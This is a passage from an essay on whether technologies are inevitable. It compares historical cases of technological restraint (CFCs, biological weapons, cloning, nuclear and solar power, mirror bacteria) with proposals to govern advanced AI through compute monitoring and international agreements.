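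A determinist can answer that such societies were not really technological civilisations. Maas replies that no reasonable definition excludes them. If a society needs monuments, writing and armies to count as a civilisation, then it is true by definition that all civilisations developed them. He takes more seriously the idea that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution should count. But historians disagree about whether that revolution depended mainly on coal, a large population, printing or a culture of improvement, and each answer makes a different set of earlier technologies important. Maas would therefore count all the cases as evidence and debate how much weight each deserves. He also responds to claims that the unusual technologies were all frivolous, obvious dead ends or simple responses to local materials and needs.

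This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore premodern history, but the cases are still weak evidence about AI. Cahokia had no literate rival on its borders, while an AI company learns within months what its competitors have done. Such quick exchange of information makes it hard for one society to develop differently from the others. On the other hand, companies that copy one another will build similar models even if several other designs would have worked just as well. Their similarity is therefore much weaker evidence of a single best solution than similarity between the Aztecs and the Spanish would be.

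### How differently history could have gone

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, imagines running history again from shortly after humans evolved and asks whether people would still invent steam engines and computers. He first gives reasons they might not. When scientists lose touch, their work diverges. Inventors also combine existing parts, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five. Some inventions then get an early lead by luck and keep it, as in Arthur's model.

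Clancy counters that only a few of the possible combinations may be useful. The laws of nature are also the same everywhere, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. An engineer can rule out a bad design without building it, or pursue a good one even if its early versions are worthless.

Clancy thinks path dependence is quite strong but has limits. He believes policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms will appear eventually. Nobody can prove this, because convincing proof would require running history more than once, as Kelly says in *Progression of the Inevitable*, but it fits the evidence. Any society that studies electricity for long enough will probably notice that a current moves a magnet, but it doesn't have to end up with 49 types of electricity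 supply in one city, as London did.

Mechanize's comparison of technological development to a stream assumes that development can end up in only one place. Some critics of the essay argue that history is full of moments when one person's decision changed its course. They are right that this can happen, but such moments don't show that technologies diverge for good, because different routes can still lead to the same technology. Clancy's evidence suggests that development tends to converge on a few basic principles but can settle on many different designs within each.

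### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom made a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them.

The conjecture is about capabilities, so it allows different technologies to provide the same capability. It also doesn't specify when a capability will arrive. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers didn't finish most of it until 1991. Sandberg stresses that the conjecture also leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive.

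The condition matters because development could cease, so the order in which technologies arrive can determine whether some of them arrive at all. Suppose a civilisation is going to invent both a weapon that could destroy it and a defence against that weapon. If it invents the defence first, it survives and goes on to develop everything else, but if it invents the weapon first and uses it, the later technologies never arrive.

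One person's judgement can affect whether technological development continues. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, technological development might have ended in much of the world.

People could also stop development on purpose. But if they banned only one technology and research continued elsewhere, the conjecture implies that somebody would eventually obtain the banned capability, though the ban might last for centuries first. Sandberg thinks the possibility of world-ending technologies is a good reason to try to prove the conjecture wrong through coordinated action.

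That would be hard, partly because of what Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it's safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. Protective technologies benefit from the same effect. If 20 funders each have a 5% chance of recognising a valuable safeguard, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64%.

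### Whether anyone can refuse a large advantage

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that this happened because nuclear power had cheap substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else was nearly as powerful and many countries built them.

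Drago objects that this narrows the claim, from technologies in general appearing once their prerequisites exist to only those with an overwhelming advantage being certain to appear. He adds that nobody can disprove the narrower claim, since its defenders can dismiss any technology that people refuse as unimportant. This is a little unfair, because the essay by Barnett and colleagues names AI in advance. If countries agreed to forgo full automation and kept to the agreement for a century, the essay would clearly be wrong.

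Their other examples are less convincing than nuclear weapons. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from going abroad, and America failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, one or a few governments were trying to stop the spread of something that already existed and others could copy. These failures are weak evidence about whether many countries acting together could prevent a technology that nobody has built yet and that needs enormous data centres.

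The argument also assumes that people's ability to coordinate is fixed. Better ways to check that people keep their promises would weaken the pressure to compete, so some critics see a race between people building tools for coordination and people automating work. The essay doesn't discuss this race, and nobody knows who would win it.

The case that AI will replace workers altogether depends on an example about cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anybody's help. Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to virtually every job.

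Their explanation of nuclear power, that people can refuse a technology that has a good substitute, suggests how to test this claim. If a cleaner with AI tools costs £10 a room and a robot costs £9, a tax of just over £1 a room on the robot keeps the cleaner in work, and a country that charges it loses little. If the robot costs £1, the tax has to be more than £9, and businesses will move to countries without it. Whether full automation is inevitable therefore depends on how well people with AI tools can compete with AI alone.

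Drago thinks assistive tools could compete for a long time. There are more individuals who want to keep earning a living than companies that want to replace them, so firms selling assistive tools would have more customers and could learn from them faster. A model trained on one person's knowledge might also do some jobs better than a general one. But Drago admits he can't guarantee this, and individuals can pay for such tools only while they still have incomes. He concludes that developers need to start building them before many people lose their jobs. His argument is speculative, as is the claim that robots will eventually be much cheaper at everything.

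### Whether, when, in what order, in what form and under whose control

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation will come, it could come in many ways. Their conclusion that people can only hasten it or wait for others to do so therefore doesn't follow.

| Question | What the evidence suggests | What could differ for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive? | Probably, if many people want it and research continues | Whether AI ever does nearly all jobs |
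| When? | Often open by decades, less so if many rivals are trying | Whether this happens in 2035 or 2060 |
| In what order? | Open when neither technology needs the other | Whether reliable safety tests come first |
| In what form? | Open in the details, less so in the basic principles | Whether people can follow a model's reasoning |
| Under whose control? | Open, but it depends partly on the form | Whether a few companies own it or millions of people do |

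Even people who believe in inevitability often accept that decisions have some influence. An essay reposted by The Living Library argues that the transistor and the laser were bound to appear roughly when they did, but that their exact designs were not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that people choose twice, when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it.

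Another reply to Mechanize, in the tradition of Marx, is that automation is inevitable but its ownership and use are not. On this view, people always look for better ways to produce what they need, and AI is the latest of these. If a few investors own the machines, workers lose their bargaining power along with their jobs, but if the public owns them, everyone could have more free time. The distinction is useful, but who controls AI depends partly on what engineers build. A model that runs only in a vast data centre will tend to belong to a company or a state, whereas one that runs on a laptop can belong to anybody, including criminals.

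The order in which technologies arrive can matter enormously, even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and Chinese doctors were already inoculating people against smallpox by 1549. If Europeans had been able to vaccinate before they crossed the Atlantic, they could have prevented many of the epidemics that killed much of the population of the Americas. Sandberg also thinks disaster is likely if very powerful AI systems arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.

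A delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose dangerously powerful AI is six years away and reliable safeguards are eight years away. If governments delay the AI by three years and safety research continues as before, the safeguards arrive a year before the AI. But if safety researchers need the newest models for their work, the delay might also set the safeguards back by two years. The AI would then still arrive first, but the world would be unprotected for one year instead of two.

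Waiting also has downsides. Besides delayed medical cures, Sandberg mentions the argument that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers have a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year, a ten-year delay adds a risk of about 2%. Considering only these risks, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who thinks ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10% should support it.

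## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or redirected

Governments and scientists have sometimes held a technology back for far longer than ten years. Matthijs Maas, who wrote *No True Scotland*, collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a promising technology. His list had about 160 candidates when he described it in an online comment, and he warned that many needed much more investigation.

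*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, gives a wide range of reasons why technologies were stopped, delayed or redirected. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it never got past the design stage. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

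AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of ethical concerns or harm to other people. This leaves out technologies that nobody wanted. There are a great many of those, and *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes Katja Grace's remark that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

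AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three technologies that its researchers have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then chose promising ones to study.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms can outweigh large profits, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators tend to refuse approval because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. Climate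 researchers largely avoided geoengineering until a prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The main doubt about these cases is whether anyone was tempted to pursue the technology. For example, faster vaccines could have been worth trillions of dollars to society during the Covid pandemic, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner.

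Neither collection shows how often restraint works. A total of 160 successes would be a success rate of 80% if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 4% if they had tried to stop 4,000. A collector looking for successes will find them in either case, and may include technologies that failed for other reasons. Maas suggests that early electric cars declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but electric cars also had heavy, weak batteries. Sandberg doubts two popular examples, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on sea trade, because their content, duration and effects are debatable.

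Collections can also make restraint look rarer than it is, because a plan that a committee rejected may survive only in an archive and is easier to overlook than a weapon that armies used. Maas adds that people often assume, wrongly, that an abandoned technology could never have worked. To estimate fairly how common restraint is, a researcher would have to list all the technologies that people wanted to stop at some past date and find out what happened to each.

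Six well-documented cases allow us to compare why technologies were stopped, delayed or redirected, though they can't provide that estimate. In each case it helps to ask who wanted the change, whether rivals could watch one another, whether there was a substitute, how people thought about the technology and how much they had already invested in it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. America banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry resisted wider limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol that rich countries would halve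 their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the agreement. Rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that included financial help for developing countries. But the alternatives were partly a result of the politics. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly gave up looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986. Once it expected to sell the replacements, it had much less reason to fight a ban that would also apply to its competitors.

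The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Cheating was fairly easy to detect, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

The Montreal Protocol limited the production of CFCs, so families could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. Otherwise, the hundreds of millions of refrigerators that contained CFCs might have given the industry enough momentum to defeat the treaty. The world redirected cooling technology without giving up cooling. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

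### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. His government thought germs were of limited use in battle, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could use against it. In 1972 America, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for regular inspections.

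The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

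The Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever America did, or they may have suspected that America was cheating too. Good inspections could have removed that suspicion, as in the Stag Hunt, but not an unconditional desire for the weapons. Inspections would have been difficult, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, using much the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

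Sandberg contrasts this with the chemical weapons treaty, which has a fairly effective enforcement organisation, though some states have still acquired and used chemical weapons. He thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has probably limited their spread even without enforcement. But the Soviet case shows that a taboo can do little to stop a powerful government that believes it can act in secret.

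### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born.

Sandberg thinks the bans on human cloning succeeded because very few people want a clone. Couples who can't conceive have other options, such as IVF and donated eggs, and cloning could easily harm the child. Most people also found the idea repugnant, and hardly any companies had invested in it.

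A clinic could attempt human cloning in secret, so low demand has probably done more than monitoring to prevent it. A case of gene editing supports this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. He had found willing parents and gone ahead without official oversight. If cloning ever offered parents something they wanted as much, the bans might turn out to have only delayed it.

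### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power stopped a large, established industry in Germany and nearly stopped new construction in America. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces the American movement to local protests, such as those that defeated a planned power station at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The protesters never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a station was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978 had been completed or started up.

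Like other technologies with increasing returns, nuclear reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. When construction slowed, companies learned more slowly, and new reactors became harder to defend. Opponents can therefore hold back a technology's development by limiting its use.

Restraining a technology can be a mistake even when it succeeds, as nuclear power suggests. AI Impacts estimates that America could save $16 billion a year by switching a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power. This assumes that better regulation would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Compared with natural gas, the saving would be marginal, so power companies with cheap gas had less reason to fight for reactors. Coal also causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power.

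Germany has not started building a nuclear reactor since 1982. Around the turn of the century, a coalition that included the Green Party decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed this decision, but after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 it decided to close all the reactors by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that closing half of the reactors cost 3.4 billion dollars a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about 0.2 billion.

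Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors doesn't fit the momentum explanation well, because a company normally keeps running a power station it has paid for. But Germans could get the electricity they depended on from other sources. The German government also didn't need to check that other countries were closing their reactors, because having fewer reactors didn't put Germany at risk of invasion.

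Unlike Germany, France committed to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, and it gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Both countries had the same technology, but factors other than mentality could help explain the difference. Germany had plenty of coal and France had much less. The French government also adopted its plan without a public or parliamentary debate, so opponents had fewer chances to stop it, whatever the French thought about reactors.

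America's halt may be only a long delay. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

### Solar power

Governments redirected electricity generation toward solar power by paying for it long before it was competitive. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000, a German law guaranteed people who fed solar electricity into the grid a fixed price for 20 years. The price started at about 50 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price of electricity, and German customers covered the cost through their bills.

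AI Impacts notes that the cost of solar power has fallen fairly steadily as total production has risen. Each doubling of production has made panels roughly a fifth cheaper. At that rate, after ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, a panel should cost about 11% of its starting price. The world's solar capacity grew more than a thousandfold between 2000 and 2024. By 2020, according to figures from the bank Lazard that AI Impacts reproduces, electricity from large American solar farms cost 29 to 42 dollars per megawatt-hour, compared with 65 to 159 for coal.

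Subsidies were only part of the reason solar power succeeded. Engineers also improved the panels, and Chinese companies built enormous factories. But these companies needed customers, and for years most of the customers were in countries with subsidies. Solar electricity is also a close substitute for electricity from coal and can use much of the same grid. The theory of directed technical change predicts that a temporary subsidy can work in such cases.

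A country could subsidise solar power without knowing whether others would do the same. Coal companies had little reason to fear solar while it was small, and many experts thought it would remain an expensive niche. By the time it threatened the coal companies, it was cheap. However, the subsidies didn't stop people from using fossil fuels. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for energy had also grown.

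### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria. They might not recognise a mirror one. If it escaped from a laboratory, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread with few natural checks. Most antibiotics would not work on it.

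Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the WHO reports an estimate that the ability to make one is at least a decade away. On 12 December 2024, a group of 38 scientists called on researchers not to create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and published 299 pages of technical analysis. Some members had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026 the magazine reported that the scientists behind the warning didn't believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

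The scientists had little to give up. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these molecules without a mirror organism. There was no industry to compensate, and no customers depended on the technology. Scientists noticed the danger while the technology was still easy to stop, which Collingridge thought was rare.

Several institutions have supported restrictions on creating mirror organisms. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium and that two research funders promised not to fund work to create them. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for clear red lines and perhaps a global forum to define them. In July 2026 the American government prohibited federally funded researchers from creating mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping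 dangerous GOF research*). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) adds that offenders face a five-year ban on new federal grants in the life sciences. It also reports that no government had yet prohibited mirror-life research by law and that scientists were divided over a ban.

Restricting federal funding may not be enough to stop research. Sandberg recalls that in 1996 Congress cut off federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and individual states paid for stem-cell research instead. The White House wants a law to cover privately funded research, and Congress would have to approve it.

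Deciding which research to stop is also hard. BBC Science Focus explains that some scientists make mirror molecules while others try to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and that someone could eventually combine their results. The WHO reports that some scientists want to prevent the creation of mirror ribosomes, the cell parts that would make mirror proteins. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends first negotiating a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare for stronger government action. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

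Scientists have so far observed the restraint, but they have had little chance to break it. It will be seriously tested if the technology becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Who wanted the change | Could rivals watch one another? | Substitute | How people saw the technology | Already invested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
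| CFCs | Scientists and governments, later producers | Mostly | Other chemicals | A clear danger after 1985 | A lot | Near-complete stop and a new direction |
| Biological weapons | Most governments, but not the Soviet one | No | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Repugnant, but useful to some armies | A moderate amount | Stop in America, secret growth in the Soviet Union |
| Human cloning | Almost everyone | Hardly | Fertility treatment | Repugnant | Very little | Stop so far |
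| Nuclear power | Protesters, then many German voters | No need | Coal, gas and later renewables | More dangerous than coal | A lot | Stop in Germany, long delay in America |
| Solar power | A few governments | No need | Solar was the substitute | An expensive niche | A lot, in fossil fuels | New direction |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists who might have made them | Partly | Molecules made by chemists | Unfamiliar, then alarming | Very little | Too early to tell |

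Collective will distinguishes these cases better than mentality or momentum does, but mainly because of what people with power wanted. Germany could give up nuclear power or subsidise solar panels without other countries' agreement, and hardly anyone wanted a human clone. Only the treaties on CFCs and biological weapons depended heavily on rivals keeping their word. The CFC treaty had trade restrictions and a way to detect cheating, while the biological weapons convention had neither. Substitutes also helped because they reduced what people had to give up.

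Momentum better explains how long a change took than whether it happened. Despite heavy investment in both technologies, almost all CFC production ended 23 years after the Montreal Protocol, and Germany closed its last nuclear reactor 12 years after Fukushima. The researchers who gave up on mirror bacteria could stop almost immediately. The Soviet programme, the clearest failure, grew mostly after the ban, so earlier investment can't fully explain why it continued.

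These six cases are a poor test of mentality, because in each one somebody noticed the choice and argued about it. A technology that a whole society never thought of stopping would not appear in a collection of attempts to stop one. Ways of thinking still influenced the outcomes. For example, fear of radiation helped the opponents of nuclear power even though coal killed far more people.

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule. Only one is a clear failure, so anything unusual about the Soviet Union, including its secrecy about nearly everything, would distinguish that failure from the successes just as well. Telling these explanations apart would take many more cases, including many failures.

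### How AI resembles the successes

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the decision. The most powerful AI models meet the first condition because training them takes enormous data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could use this by moving every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and forbidding training above a certain amount of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons the strongest precedents for such a system, because both combine legal obligations with inspections.

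The plan in *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing AI models, just as the Montreal Protocol let people keep their old refrigerators. This would avoid much of the opposition from businesses that already depend on AI.

Superintelligence also has possible substitutes. A hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need one, just as a drug company that wants mirror molecules doesn't need mirror bacteria. As with solar power, a government can pay for protective technology without waiting for an international agreement. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that America should do this by accelerating both beneficial and defensive technologies, since AI won't automatically solve the most important problems first.

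Like the scientists who once hoped to make mirror bacteria, some of the people who build AI now want limits. That makes the 2026 proposals from AI companies more promising than a campaign by outsiders alone. But the scientists stopped their work, while the companies have mostly asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

### How military and commercial value sets AI apart

Developers can make money from AI at almost every stage. Maas thinks some technologies were easier to give up because they took a long time to develop, with uncertain rewards and nothing profitable to sell along the way. This describes mirror bacteria well, but AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to train the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power. The commenter argues that politicians will find it harder to win support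 for strict regulation of AI, because a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

In 2023 AI Impacts noted that the value at stake in its three cases was large compared with annual funding for AI, which it put at around 100 billion dollars. That comparison is much less reassuring now that four companies have planned to spend 725 billion dollars in 2026, partly on AI. AI companies can also keep more of the gains, whereas many of the benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, go to the public.

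Governments would find it harder to refuse AI's military advantages than to close nuclear power stations. America could give up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones, but it has no obvious substitute for AI that could plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers better than any person. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that any agreement would have to cover the whole world, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It accepts that America and China were not yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

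Even if they were, inspectors would have to keep up with better software. The same paper reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. A limit on computing power would have to keep falling, or governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, as *The Closing Window* proposes. AI Impacts also points out that inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a large data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

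A ban on dangerous AI would also have to work better than most earlier bans. The ozone layer could recover even though somebody secretly made CFCs for several years, because violations on that scale did little damage. If one AI system could cause a global disaster, a single violation might lead to one. A ban on mirror bacteria would have the same problem, but violators would have far less to gain.

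Rivals also have to think the agreement is fair. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, America proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. American companies that want China to stop while it is several months behind face the same objection.

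The precedents are more encouraging for a narrower agreement, such as a ban on AI models whose reasoning nobody can follow, because developers would have a close substitute. Armies might still want a banned model if it were slightly more capable, so the agreement would need inspections from the start, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.
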